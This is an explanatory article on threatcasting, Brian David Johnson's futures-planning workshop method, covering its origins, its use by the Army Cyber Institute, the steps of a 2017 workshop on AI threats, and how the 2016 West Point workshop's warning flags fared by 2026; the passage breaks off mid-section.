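# Threatcasting: Brian David Johnson's method for planning against future threats, and its use by the Army Cyber Institute

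## What is threatcasting, and where did it come from?

Threatcasting is a workshop method for planning against threats about ten years ahead. Small mixed groups write a story about a person harmed by a future threat, then work backwards to identify steps that could prevent or reduce the harm and events that would signal it was coming. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed the method from his work at the chipmaker Intel. Most of what he has published about it comes from his collaboration since 2016 with the Army Cyber Institute, a think tank at the US Military Academy at West Point.

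*What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*, a 2017 article in the online magazine Slate, gives an example of what such a group produces, a story about a character called Harriet Downs. Johnson wrote the article with his main co-author, Natalie Vanatta, an Army officer and mathematician. In 2027, Harriet programs the AI trading bots at Goldman Sachs. She has a husband, two children and a new house in Sevenoaks. On the train into London, a man with a lion tattoo on his neck shows her a video of something she did one night after drinking too much. She will lose her family and her job unless she adds a small piece of code to the bots, which will make them sell millions of shares at once. The market will collapse for a split second, and the man's friends, who have bet on the fall, will make billions.

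This story is a threat future, which shows a threat appearing in the ordinary life of a named person in a particular place. The entry point, an employee with a secret and access to the code, is more interesting than the crash because a bank can do something about it now. Johnson and Vanatta suggest that a personnel manager who reads the story might realise that her firm needs a safe way for staff to report a crime.

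### The methods it borrows

Very little of threatcasting was new. Vanatta and Johnson (2018) acknowledge what they borrowed in *Threatcasting*, a technical note for a defence modelling journal, and most of it comes from four older methods.

In scenario planning, an organisation writes several accounts of the world it may face and asks how its plans would fare in each. A common version crosses two uncertain forces to get four scenarios. Johnson and Vanatta give the example of a carmaker considering petrol prices and unemployment. Both could rise, both could fall, or one could rise while the other falls. They call the technique necessary but insufficient. They argue that two forces are too few and that the future may not lie at the extremes of either. A nuclear power company that plots politics against technology, for example, could still miss a decisive regulation. They also complain that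 the resulting scenarios lack detail, give the organisation few clear actions, and treat the future as outside its control.

This criticism is about right for the two-force exercise but unfair to scenario planning in general. The grid is one technique among several, and the Shell planners who made scenarios famous in the 1970s did not depend on it. Peter Schwartz, whose *The Art of the Long View* (1991) did much to popularise the approach, has planners work out what the scenarios imply for a particular decision and then choose leading indicators to watch. Those indicators closely resemble threatcasting's warning events. The point about control also overlooks that scenario planners describe conditions the organisation cannot control in order to test the decisions it can. Threatcasting does differ in scale, since its story is about one person, and in requiring the group to propose actions before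 the session ends.

Threatcasting borrows less from the Delphi method, which came from the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Threatcasting also uses experts but drops most of this process. Specialists record short talks about where their fields are heading, and the workshop participants decide what matters in them. Vanatta and Johnson value the talks partly as a source of contradictory opinions, whereas a Delphi organiser often hopes the panel will converge.

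Backcasting means reasoning backwards from an imagined future to the steps that lead there. Vanatta and Johnson take it from John Robinson, whose 1990 article *Futures Under Glass* concerns "how desirable futures can be attained". Robinson's planner picks a future that people want, works back to the present, and finds out whether that future is physically feasible and what policies would bring it about. Threatcasting starts from a future that people want to avoid, so the planner has to think about all the routes into it instead of finding one that works. For example, if Harriet reported her blackmailer, he could try a programmer at another bank. Threatcasting also tests feasibility more loosely, by having workshop moderators question each group about the plausibility of its story.

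Johnson has not given up on desirable futures. In IEEE's *Brian David Johnson on Futurecasting, Threatcasting, and Building Our Children's Robots* (2017), an interview for the engineers' association, he described futurecasting, his broader practice, as working back from good futures and bad ones alike. Threatcasting is the branch that deals with the bad ones. (Confusingly, "futurecasting" is also his name for the phase of a threatcasting workshop in which groups build their stories.)

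The fourth ingredient is Johnson's own technique, the science-fiction prototype, a short story grounded in research that explores what a technology could do to people. He published a book on it for designers in 2011. Each story has a person in a place with a problem. In threatcasting, this forces a group to move from broad statements about AI or the economy to details it can argue over. Somebody has to decide what Harriet's job is, who depends on her and what the man on the train wants. Vanatta and Johnson also borrow from the futures wheel, another foresight exercise, in which participants trace the consequences of a change and then the consequences of those.

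### Intel, and the problem of dates

The ten-year horizon fits Johnson's work at Intel. According to *Threatcasting* (Johnson, Vanatta and Coon, 2021), the method's textbook, Intel took about ten years to design, develop and deploy a microprocessor, so it had to know what people would want from computers a decade later. Johnson's job was to work that out. Managers also used the futures he described to plan hiring, look for partners and possible acquisitions, and file patents. The marketing department liked them too. Threatcasting grew from the same routine, but it asked which futures the company did not want.

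Vanatta and Johnson later gave different reasons for looking ten years ahead. A decade is longer than most political administrations, most executives' appointments and participants' current projects, so people can let go of their present attachments. It is also near enough that current research is still relevant. These reasons are sensible, but they read more like a defence of an inherited number than an explanation of how it was chosen.

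Threatcasting's starting date is less certain. Johnson and Vanatta say that it emerged in 2007 as a variation on futurecasting, which Johnson had created while working as a futurist. Johnson and colleagues put him at Intel as chief futurist in the "early 2000's". But Arizona State University's staff profile, *Brian Johnson*, dates his appointment as Intel's first futurist to 2009, and his publisher, Hachette Children's Group, gives his years in the post as 2009 to 2016 in *Brian David Johnson*. According to the university profile, he also spent more than a decade at the company, so he could well have been doing the work in 2007 without the title.

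According to another account, in which threatcasting and futurecasting are two names for the same thing, Johnson started in 2011. That may explain the difference in dates, because his futurist work at Intel reached a wider public that year through the book on prototyping and a profile in Forbes. George Hemingway, a consultant at the Stratalis Group, was also using the word "futurecasting" by January 2013, for corporate strategy in the mining industry.

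Two documents are credited with early use of the word "threatcasting". One is Hemingway's 2013 article *Futurecasting the Mining Industry*, although the word in its title is "futurecasting". The other, the earliest connected with Johnson, is a report on firefighting in the Colorado Springs Gazette of 21 February 2014. Two weeks earlier, the US Air Force Academy, in the same city, had announced a session under the heading "'Future-casting' wildfires". This matches the textbook, in which Johnson and colleagues recall early work with the Academy on cyber warfare, autonomous weapons and nuclear proliferation, and with the Federal Emergency Management Agency on wildfires and earthquakes. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so those sessions had to concentrate on limiting the damage and recovering from it, and both aims are still part of the method.

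Johnson's own account is the main source for anything before 2011. Vanatta and Johnson (2020), in the handbook chapter *Threatcasting in a Military Setting*, explain that this is because the first corporate users, including Intel and the design-software company Autodesk, kept the work confidential to protect product strategies and other secrets. The 2007 date is believable for the practice, but Johnson's use of the name is documented only from 2014, and the detailed public accounts of the procedure begin with the West Point work.

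### West Point and Arizona State

The Army Cyber Institute exists to prevent strategic surprise in cyberspace, so its staff scan for new developments three to ten years ahead. The Army had reason to doubt its foresight. Vanatta and Johnson often cite Robert Gates, who as Secretary of Defense told West Point cadets in 2011 that the United States had failed to predict any of its military engagements since Vietnam. Threatcasting looked ten years ahead, the far end of the Institute's range. Vanatta and Johnson say this filled a gap, because the operational force does not look that far ahead and the long-range thinkers at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command start further out. The Institute also had far more possible subjects than researchers, so it used threatcasting to choose part of its research programme.

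Vanatta brought a background in mathematical modelling to the partnership. She has a doctorate in applied mathematics and degrees in computer engineering and systems engineering, and she taught modelling at West Point. The first West Point workshop was held in August 2016. Vanatta was an Army major when she and Johnson presented its results the following January in *A Widening Attack Plain*, a talk at the ShmooCon security conference (Johnson and Vanatta, 2017). By late 2018 she was a professor at West Point and led a military team that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack.

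The 2018 note opens with an example from Vanatta's classroom. In 1941 Admiral King used a mathematical model to set priorities for building ships for a war on two oceans. She writes that cyber conflict is harder to model. She and Johnson still call the groups' stories "effects-based models", meaning that a group follows a threat through its effects on one person. These models are qualitative, but a cadet, Nolan Hedglin, started to turn one into a computer simulation for a 2018 honours thesis, with attackers, defenders and ordinary users as interacting agents. His work was still a proof of concept when Vanatta and Johnson described it.

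The collaboration gained a permanent base in early 2017, when Arizona State University opened its Threatcasting Lab with Johnson as director. Johnson and colleagues date the launch to 14 February. The Army Cyber Institute and the university promised two sessions a year for five years in a press release that month, *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017). The sessions were to alternate between the east and west coasts, and each was to produce a public report. The second workshop met in Tempe, Arizona, that May with 47 participants, and Harriet's story is part of the same work on weaponised AI. Johnson told IEEE that the lab also aimed to document the process well enough for other people to run it without him.

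The 2021 textbook was the main result of that aim. Its third author, Cyndi Coon, is an applied futurist and a co-founder of the lab. Half of the book explains the method, and the other half is a handbook for running it with a large group, with a small group or alone. The book also includes a practice project on the next biological public health crisis. It records some of the lab's customs, such as opening big meetings with a poem, often a passage from T. S. Eliot's "Burnt Norton", on the theory that people who expect to discuss threats will find poetry a little uncomfortable and so be readier to think beyond the present.

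### The lab, Johnson and the Institute in 2025 and 2026

The lab's military and government work continued into the 2020s. The Arizona Board of Regents lists eight research grants to Johnson, including one for threatcasting weapons of mass destruction. Another, from West Point, ran from May 2022 to May 2023 and was for threatcasting "microtargeting", the tailoring of messages to individuals. The Institute's staff had also taken up the method. In West Point's *Building relationships to combat future cyber threats*, Major Jessica Dawson, who led the Institute's research on information warfare, credited an Army reservist, Captain Maxim Kovalsky, with leading the development of one of the Institute's threatcastings.

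All eight of Johnson's grants have ended, including one that paid for the lab's work with the SecureAmerica Institute until the last day of 2024. The workshops may have continued with other funding, but the clearest signs of activity in 2025 and 2026 are books. Johnson and Coon (2026) return to the older name and to business strategy in *Futurecasting*, which has a publication date of 18 August. Its chapters run from Phase 0 to Phase 5, as in the threatcasting textbook. Johnson and Coon also want users to go back to their old models and look for landmarks that show which future is arriving. The same series, which Johnson edits with Vanatta, has a second title for 2026, Christopher Owens's *Storycasting*. Coon co-founded Threatcasting.ai and is its director.

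The Army Cyber Institute still works on emerging threats, and it also uses methods other than threatcasting. In September 2025 its researchers demonstrated electronic warfare to the Army's principal cyber adviser, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Principal Cyber Advisor engages cadets and faculty during West Point visit*. In April 2026 it was a partner in a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon for 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The exercise was meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Like threatcasting, a tabletop exercise has people talk through an imagined crisis, but this one served a much nearer goal than preparing for threats ten years away.

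Johnson wanted others to run threatcasting without him, and they now do, in a reduced form. Hyzy (2025), in *What Is Threatcasting?*, an introduction for technology companies, recommends starting with a two-hour workshop on a single product feature, such as a payment system.

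## How does a threatcasting workshop work, step by step?

A threatcasting project has a preparatory phase and four numbered phases. The best-documented example is Threatcasting West, a workshop on AI and related defence questions that Johnson and Vanatta ran in Tempe on 1 and 2 May 2017. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) prints the groups' working forms unedited, so readers can compare what the organisers asked for with what the groups wrote.

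### Phase zero: the subject and the people

The organisers first settle the subject, the research question and who will use the results, then choose the experts and the participants. Early accounts of the method did not number this work as a phase, but Brown's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking Like a Futurist* (2021), treats it as phase zero. Johnson was on the dissertation's supervising committee.

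The organisers find a subject by asking senior people in the field, and some outside it, what worries them most and what they think everyone else is neglecting. Vanatta and Johnson warn that participants given too broad a subject write less detailed stories. The Tempe subject was still fairly broad, covering advances in AI, the growing difficulty of spying in secret, the complexity of computer code, and the division of work between people and machines.

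Most participants have to be practitioners, because each group needs someone who knows how to stop the kind of threat it imagines. The organisers add a few outsiders, trained futurists and young people. The 47 participants at the Tempe workshop included Secret Service strategists, officers from several Army commands, military cadets, academics, and staff from Intel, Lockheed Martin and Capital One, according to the Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017). They worked in groups of three or four so that everyone would get to speak.

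Every story takes place ten years ahead, which at Tempe meant 2027. Vanatta and Johnson point out that ten years helps people let go of the present and is longer than most participants' current bosses will be in charge. A major can describe an Army system failing in 2027 without criticising the colonel who runs it today. The drawback is that few participants will still be in the same job when the later actions are due, so their successors have to take over the plan.

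### Phase one: from talks to numbered lists

Participants watch the experts' recorded talks, which Vanatta and Johnson say usually last 10 to 15 minutes. At Tempe the organisers also used existing talks, including Sam Harris's public TED talk on controlling AI and a conference talk by Genevieve Bell, who responds to the previous speaker in the transcript.

Everyone watched all six talks, but each group took notes on only one. Members wrote down each point that struck them, its implications, whether these were good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. "We" could mean the group, a larger organisation or the whole human race. For example, one group noted from Dave Gioe's talk that people with security clearances were at more risk than ever. The implication was that foreign intelligence services could pick out those with the most sensitive access. The group marked this as negative and proposed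 a new agency to vet and protect them.

The organisers then combined the notes into one numbered list for each expert. The table gives the length of each list and the points that one group, number 1214, used to build its story on the second day.

| Expert and subject | Points on the list | Point used by group 1214 |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Bell, anthropologist, on how to question AI | 19 | AI is another manifestation of being human |
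| Sam Harris, writer, on keeping control of AI | 15 | There is an unregulated race to build the first super-AI |
| Dave Gioe, on intelligence work in the cyber age | 10 | People with security clearances are at more risk than ever |
| Paul Thomas, on economics | 15 | Organisations must re-examine their economic and risk models |
| Andre LeBlanc, on AI in industry | 11 | The next generation of AI will be adaptive, self-learning and intuitive |
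| Natalie Vanatta, on her interviews with experts | 20 | A society of separatists will have rejected AI and digital life |

The lists contain repeats because two or three groups covered each expert and the organisers mostly pasted their notes together. For example, the point that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence appears three times, in slightly different words, among the 15 points from Harris's talk.

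### Phase two: dice, a person and an event

Each group rolls a 20-sided die to choose one point from each list. Johnson and colleagues explain that without the dice, people tend to choose easy points that fit the future they already expect. The roll forces them to combine ideas they would not have put together themselves.

The number of possible combinations is

19 × 15 × 10 × 15 × 11 × 20 = 9,405,000.

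The workshop produced 22 stories, or about one for every 427,500 combinations. Because some points are repeated, the number of distinct combinations is much lower. If a fifth of every list were duplicates, about 2.5 million would remain. But one combination can lead to any number of stories, because the group still invents the person, the place and the threat.

A sample of 22 stories covers individual points better. With fair rolls, any given point has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at least once if it is on the list of ten, and a 68 per cent chance if it is on the list of 20. But a particular pair of points, one from each of two 15-point lists, has only about a 9 per cent chance of appearing together in at least one story. If a danger arises only when two developments coincide, the workshop will probably miss it, so a threat's absence from the stories is very weak evidence that it is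 unimportant.

The sample can turn up threats that people had not considered and show which ideas recur from different starting points. More than ten of the Tempe stories were about using AI to watch and coerce people, but that does not make coercion the most likely threat of 2027. The groups had all heard the same six talks, one of which included a warning about people with security clearances, and blackmail is easy to build a story around. The dice randomise the prompts but do not affect what the participants find interesting.

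The selection was not completely random either. On both days group 5 took all six of its points from LeBlanc's list, and on the first day group 14 took all of its points from Bell's. The separatists in group 1214's future do not appear on Vanatta's published list. They may have come from a "wild card", an extra prompt that groups received on the second day. Groups also rolled that day to decide whether their adversary was a criminal organisation or a state.

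Once it has its points, the group invents a person. At Tempe, each group had 15 minutes to decide who this person was, where they lived and what threatened them. It then chose two questions to answer about the event (the moment the threat reaches the person) and two about the adversary. It had 10 minutes for each pair on the first day and 15 on the second. Moderators, who are usually trained futurists, went round questioning the groups as they worked.

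The forms also had a space for the experience the group wanted the person to have and the one it wanted them to avoid. The group that invented Harriet, the blackmailed programmer, wanted her to avoid an encounter in which a gang plays her a video stolen from her augmented-reality glasses. In the better version, software at the bank where she works has already estimated an 83 per cent chance that someone will blackmail her, so the bank freezes her access and offers her help. But the group recognised that such software would work best if it could read employees' private email, track their phones and search street-camera footage for their faces, and wondered how much of this the staff would accept. The published story leaves out nearly all of this, although it is the most useful part of the exercise for a bank.

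Group 1214 was probably a merger of groups 12 and 14, judging by its number; those two had worked separately the day before. The person in its scenario was Gill, a tech billionaire whose American researchers are building an AI to distribute electricity efficiently in cities. A childhood friend, now president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, persuades Gill to move the team there with generous government support. The AI comes online in 2027, and the researchers soon discover that the government is using it to direct an army of robots against a neighbouring country. They recognise their work because the attack disrupts the electricity grid so effectively. The friend had been passing the technology on. The team, now in danger, asks the United States for help, and the host country invades a second neighbour.

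The group then went over the same events from the adversary's side. The host government's main obstacle was that it lacked expertise in AI and robotics, which was why it needed the Americans. It also had to build its own research capability and find an industrial partner willing to manufacture the robots without attracting suspicion. This is probably the most valuable step in phase two, because anything the adversary needs gives others a possible way to stop it.

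### Phase three: gates, flags and milestones

Phase three is the backcasting, which Vanatta and Johnson formally call "time-phased, alternative-action definition". The group has to produce gates, flags and milestones.

A gate is an action defenders can take that could disrupt the threat, mitigate it or help people recover from it. The defenders may be a government, an army, a company or anyone else with the power to act. The form has a column for naming who is responsible.

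A flag is an event or technical advance outside the defenders' control that signals that the threat future is approaching. Under the full definition, it must also be irreversible, meaning that it commits later events to a path. The form at Tempe left this condition out. Participants only had to list things that defenders could not control, that would significantly affect the future, and that were worth watching for.

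Milestones are objectives to meet within four and eight years in order to disrupt the threat, mitigate it or prepare to recover from it. At Tempe, the first set covered 2018 to 2022 and the second covered 2022 to 2026. Harriet's group wanted wider use of encryption in the first period. In the second, it wanted a security label for connected devices, like the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, and an independent body to test the devices.

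Group 1214 had three gates:

- Government, with help from universities and industry, should work out which civilian AI research could be turned into a weapon and make sure that the researchers know.
- Countries should secure their infrastructure and build in backups for critical systems.
- AI research should be an open, collective effort that no single nation or company controls.

The first gate suits the story best, since Gill might not have moved if he had understood what others could do with his grid controller. The backups would make the attack less damaging. Vanatta and Johnson admit that the call for open research is more of an aspiration. A more serious problem is that open research would make expertise easier to get, and a lack of expertise was the adversary's main obstacle.

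The group's flags were growing economic incentives to develop AI, the spread of AI and other technologies until private companies can match the abilities of states, and the host country's imbalance between plentiful money and limited technology and influence. None of them fully meets the definition. Economic incentives were already strong in 2017, and governments can influence them through taxes and subsidies. The host country's imbalance is a standing condition rather than an event, and it could disappear if the money ran out or the country trained its own engineers. The spread of powerful technology comes closest because it is hard to reverse, but it is gradual, and the group set no threshold for deciding when it had happened. This flag also conflicts with the call for open research, which would speed up the spread.

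This matters because Vanatta and Johnson want people to check later whether the flags have appeared, and suggest a program that would search the internet for them. It would be hard for a program to search for "economic incentives". A foreign government obtaining a working copy of a grid-control AI, an example from the group's own story, would be a better flag because it is a definite event and nobody could be sure of getting every copy back.

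Other groups had similar trouble. One listed corporate greed as a flag, and another listed the anarchic state of the world. Group 12 left its flags and milestones blank on the first day. On the second, group 5 wrote its gates from the villain's point of view, and its plan for 2018 to 2022 has a corrupt Chinese commander stockpiling money in offshore accounts. One better answer came from a group whose story involved AI doctors in Lagos. It would watch for the point at which they became cheaper than human doctors, which somebody could at least check. Some of the weakness probably comes from the form's missing condition and hurried timetable, and some from the difficulty of the task, since it is much easier to say what would make the future worse than to name the event after which it cannot get better.

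The groups end the phase by telling their stories to the whole room, and the discussion often produces more gates and flags. Workshops usually do three or four rounds of phases two and three, with new rolls each time, because people get faster and more adventurous once they know the forms. The Tempe workshop had time for only two rounds, one each day.

### Phase four: from 22 stories to a report

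After the workshop, four researchers spent 30 days going through the stories and forms separately. They did not share their thoughts, so that a dominant personality could not steer the others. They also added details from their own expertise, so the findings were not only the participants' views.

The four then met for a day to compare notes and agree on the main threats and themes. Analysts at this stage group similar stories and look for subjects that the experts stressed but the groups ignored, which partly makes up for the small sample. Over the next 60 days the team did further research, turned some of the outlines into finished stories and wrote the report.

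*The New Dogs of War*, published in September 2017, has 170 pages, most of them talk transcripts and raw forms. It covers three threats: AI surveillance and coercion, the AI weapons factory, and the "careless destabilization" of national security, in which AI undermines jobs, the economy and public trust while nobody corrects its course. It sorts its proposed actions by who should take them. They range from an international organisation to prevent the weaponisation of AI to advice that individuals should trust their gut.

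Gill's story became the main illustration of the weapons factory. Johnson and colleagues raised the stakes by having Gill's AI manage the world's energy and end climate change. More importantly, they turned one man's mistake into a general problem of detection. The group had described a single deceived research team, and the analysts saw that nobody had a list of signs for recognising an AI weapons factory. An inspector looking for a nuclear weapons programme can watch for plutonium, centrifuges and physicists, but an AI weapons factory has the same ingredients as a computer-games studio.

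The report reflects the group's third gate less closely. It does call for public funding and more open sharing of research, but in discussing what would happen if a country with different values developed "true" AI first, Johnson and colleagues conclude that "we need to be first to the AI market". Group 1214 had proposed nearly the opposite, that no single nation should control AI, but a reader of the main text alone would not know this.

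### Engineering a Traitor

Few senior leaders were likely to read 170 pages, and Vanatta and Johnson found that technical reports did not always hold their attention. Many of the stories about surveillance and coercion, like Harriet's, also had only an indirect connection with soldiers, which was a drawback for an Army audience. The team therefore used the weaknesses these stories had in common to build a new story about an officer. *Engineering a Traitor* (Johnson, 2018) tells it as a short graphic novella.

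The main character, Roberts, is an Army engineer in Texas in 2027. A militia wants the building codes he can access. Scott writes in *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare* that the militia uses AI to manipulate what he sees, including the news, which it selects to fill him with despair, and that he unknowingly helps cause a missile attack on central Houston. Unlike Harriet, who knew that someone was blackmailing her, Roberts has no warning, and he may not show the signs that soldiers learn to look for in a disloyal colleague.

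Accounts of the novella's intended readers differ. In the technical note, Vanatta and Johnson present it as a way to reach senior leaders who lack the time or inclination to read a report. But in an interview quoted in WORLD's *Color of war*, Vanatta said the series of four novellas it belongs to was aimed at "junior soldiers and young officers", and Crowder (2018), in *Unfunny comics*, also reported that the Institute had young soldiers particularly in mind. The novella could serve both audiences, though they can act on it in different ways. A lieutenant may learn to be suspicious of a news feed that has turned relentlessly bleak, but only someone with a budget can pay for a gate. Vanatta and Johnson hope that both groups will start to work out for themselves how the Army could have protected Roberts.

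## What did the first West Point workshop foresee for 2026, and what happened?

Most of the first workshop's stories are set around 2026, so they can now be compared with what happened. The Tempe stories are set in 2027 and could still come true. The first workshop took place at West Point over two days in August 2016. Johnson and Vanatta list 25 participants in its report, also called *A Widening Attack Plain*, and 13 of them worked for the Army Cyber Institute. The others included Chris Claremont, who wrote X-Men comics, and people from places such as Citigroup, the New York Police Department and Carnegie Mellon University.

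The teams worked from seven inputs. The psychologist Steven Neuberg explained how people detect threats and why they struggle to look far ahead. Johnson talked about machines that sense and interpret their surroundings. Four other speakers covered ground warfare in 2050, internet security, supply chains and terrorists' use of technology. The seventh input was a set of cybersecurity scenarios for 2020 from the University of California, Berkeley. The seven teams rolled dice to combine points from these inputs, and each wrote one future a day, for a total of fourteen. Two are set after the target date of 2026, one about a bombing at the 2028 Olympics and the other about a German factory worker in 2050.

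### The refrigerators

Johnson and Vanatta open the report with Mike, who supervises a distribution centre in Brooklyn in 2025. Terrorists take over millions of smart refrigerators around New York and make them all order milk. The AI that runs the supply chain is built to maximise profit, so it moves groceries ahead of everything else, including spare parts for the scanners that check shipping containers for radioactive material. With the scanners out of action, a container holding a dirty bomb gets through. The bomb goes off early, near the port. Mike works out the purpose of the milk orders shortly before he dies of radiation poisoning.

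The group's own form is sillier but makes the point more clearly. In it, Mike is Michael Charles Hammer, who "can't touch" the software. The group wanted him to have a manual override. With one, he could have sent the spare parts through as soon as the milk orders looked wrong.

Part of this story soon came true, but the full chain of events from milk to bomb has not happened. In October 2016, two months after the workshop, attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, to make many popular websites unreachable. The group had picked a real weakness, but specialists already knew about it. Security researchers had been warning about household devices for years, and in 2014 the company Proofpoint reported junk email from a network that it said included a refrigerator.

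In other stories, a nurse in Chicago discovers that a foreign competitor has sabotaged her patients' insulin pumps. A soldier's wife faces a false story of infidelity that an adversary has spread on social media to damage her husband's morale. The Chinese navy captures a Philippine fishing boat after it follows false satellite positions. The Olympics story correctly places the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, which was still bidding for the 2024 Games when the group wrote it, though this has no bearing on whether anyone will attack the Games.

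### Two threats and two responses

A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone could attack it. Johnson and Vanatta extend this surface into a "plain" that runs from data, through people's social lives and physical systems, to violence. They expected more "blended" attacks that cross the plain, like the one on Mike. They also sorted the fourteen futures into two threats and two kinds of action.

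Johnson and Vanatta call one threat the "War on Reality". Automated systems act on data that they often cannot check, so an attacker who corrupts the data can control what they do. AI makes this worse because it runs more of these systems and helps attackers. Johnson and Vanatta cite a good example from April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report a bombing at the White House. Share prices fell by about 1 per cent, briefly wiping out $136 billion in value. False satellite signals have since become a routine hazard for ships and aircraft near several war zones, so the fishing-boat story has proved realistic.

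The other threat is that "efficiency is easy to hack". Companies reward managers for cutting costs and raising output, so they automate quickly and add security late. An attacker who knows what a system is designed to maximise can also use that goal against it. There is good evidence for the general weakness. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and suppliers that normally delivered parts just in time lost their main customer overnight. But those attackers only disabled computers. There is much less evidence for the kind of attack in the milk story, where false orders cause a system to do damage by following its own priorities.

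One kind of action, "The Need for Norms", covers international rules for behaviour in cyberspace and minimum security standards. The other, "Living in the New Reality", is based on the admission that the Army cannot defend most of the attack plain, so companies, universities and the public have to defend much of it themselves.

Johnson and Vanatta sort the gates, or defensive actions, by how much control the Army has over them. The Army could encrypt its own systems and encourage soldiers to build face-to-face friendships that would survive a digital catastrophe. It could work with others on a national centre for sharing threat reports, or on an AI fact-checker that scores how likely a piece of information is to be true. For other actions it could only use its influence, for example through a public campaign modelled on the anti-drugs advertisements of the 1980s. Johnson and Vanatta recommend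 putting more effort into collaboration and influence because the direct actions are easiest. This is reasonable, but it makes much of the plan depend on people the Army does not command.

### What became of the flags

The report lists 24 flags, which are supposedly irreversible warning events. Three are about technology, nine about attacks and twelve about society. The table covers ten of the 24.

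| Flag | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The US renounces NATO membership | Still a member in December 2026 | Did not happen |
| The US cancels NAFTA and the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) | Left the TPP in January 2017; replaced NAFTA in 2020 | Partly happened |
| The US reverses net neutrality | Repealed in 2017, restored on paper in 2024, struck down in 2025 | Happened |
| The EU's privacy laws disappear | A stronger privacy law took effect in 2018 | Did not happen |
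| Global recession | World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, then recovered | Happened |
| The US creates a separate cyber service | None by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| A hack of an automated vehicle kills someone | No confirmed case by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| The US openly answers a cyberattack with armed force | No clear case by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| A hack badly damages a major company's profits | The NotPetya attack cost the shipping company Maersk at least $200 million in 2017 | Happened |
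| A "Cyber 9-11" or media equivalent | Depends on what counts | Too vague |

Of the flags that did not happen, the NATO one came closest. In April 2026 President Trump, angry that the allies had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, said he was "absolutely" considering leaving, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). By the end of June the US appeared to be pulling back from European security more quickly, as Liana Fix wrote in the Council's *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO*. The tone later improved. NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) describes an "outstanding meeting" between Trump and Secretary General Mark Rutte on 25 November, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio attended a meeting of the alliance's foreign ministers a week later, where he and Rutte gave their *Remarks*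 (2026). Anyone watching only for a formal exit would have recorded nothing all year, even though Europe's defence was changing, so a flag for a large withdrawal of troops would have been more useful.

"Cancels" is a poor word for what happened to NAFTA or its replacement. The US ended NAFTA by negotiating a new agreement with Canada and Mexico, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). On 1 July 2026 the administration declined to renew the USMCA and said that it would seek new deals, according to ABC News' *US won't renew trade deal with Mexico and Canada* (2026). The agreement stayed in force while the three countries negotiated, as Law360's *US Not Renewing USMCA, But Deal Still In Force For Now* explains. In September Trump ruled out withdrawal, as Fonseca (2026) reported in *Trump Rules Out Leaving the USMCA*.

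The test of irreversibility failed badly for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the rule in 2017 and voted to restore it in 2024, but a federal court struck down the restored rules in January 2025 before they had taken effect. The global recession also happened, but it did not last, so it was not a point of no return either.

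On a loose reading, the armed-response flag had appeared before anyone wrote it down. In August 2015, a year before the workshop, a US drone strike killed Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State hacker who had helped publish American soldiers' personal details. The Pentagon confirmed his death. Hussain was also a recruiter in a war the US was already fighting, so the strike was hardly a reply to one cyberattack.

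Some flags were already in the news when the Army Cyber Institute announced the report on 22 February 2017. Johnson and Vanatta illustrate the flag about killer robots with the Dallas police, who had used a robot to kill a gunman in July 2016. A person controlled that robot, and Johnson and Vanatta say the next step would be a machine that decides for itself. They illustrate the flag about election hacking with a December 2016 news story on Russian interference. The participants wrote that flag in August 2016, when the press was already reporting that Russia was suspected of stealing emails from the Democratic Party. Neither flag should count as foresight, and nor should the one about the TPP, since Trump had withdrawn the United States from it a month before the announcement.

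The original worksheets help explain the political flags. One team listed leaving NATO and cancelling the two trade agreements together, and its next entry, which the published list leaves out, was "November 8th, 2016", the date of the presidential election. Trump was campaigning against both agreements and had questioned the value of NATO. The team was sensibly writing down what might follow if he won, but it was thinking about the next three months rather than the next ten years.

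The flags that did happen were fairly easy to predict. There had been four global recessions since 1975, so another within ten years was quite likely. The net neutrality rules dated only from 2015 and had passed on a party-line vote, so a change of president put them at risk. Hackers had already cost large companies such as Target and Sony a great deal of money.

Grouping the flags into one list also made it unclear which story most of them belonged to. Johnson and Vanatta advise that if an expected flag fails to appear, people should reconsider the future it belongs to. They could do that with the story of the German factory worker, which assumes that NATO and the EU are crumbling. Another flag was a separate US cyber service. None was created, but it is hard to say which story that should have led anyone to reconsider. Some of the best flags never made it from the worksheets into the list.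 The fishing-boat group would have watched for China to field its own satellite navigation system, which reached global coverage in 2020. China had already announced this plan, so the prediction was not impressive, but the flag was a definite event clearly connected to the threat.

### Attackers, AI and trucks

Four statements about the mid-2020s are specific enough to compare with what followed.

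Johnson and Vanatta expected that attackers would need "very little technological expertise" and that buying an attack would be as easy as buying an app. They were mostly right. Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells information about cyber threats, found that advances in AI had made it easier for both states and criminals to become attackers. The company has a commercial interest in alarming its customers, but the trend is hardly in doubt. Johnson and Vanatta were also describing something that had already started, since criminals were renting out attacks in 2016. They also wrote "Everyone can hack", which goes too far. A beginner with cheap tools still needs to know which company is worth attacking and how to collect a ransom without getting caught.

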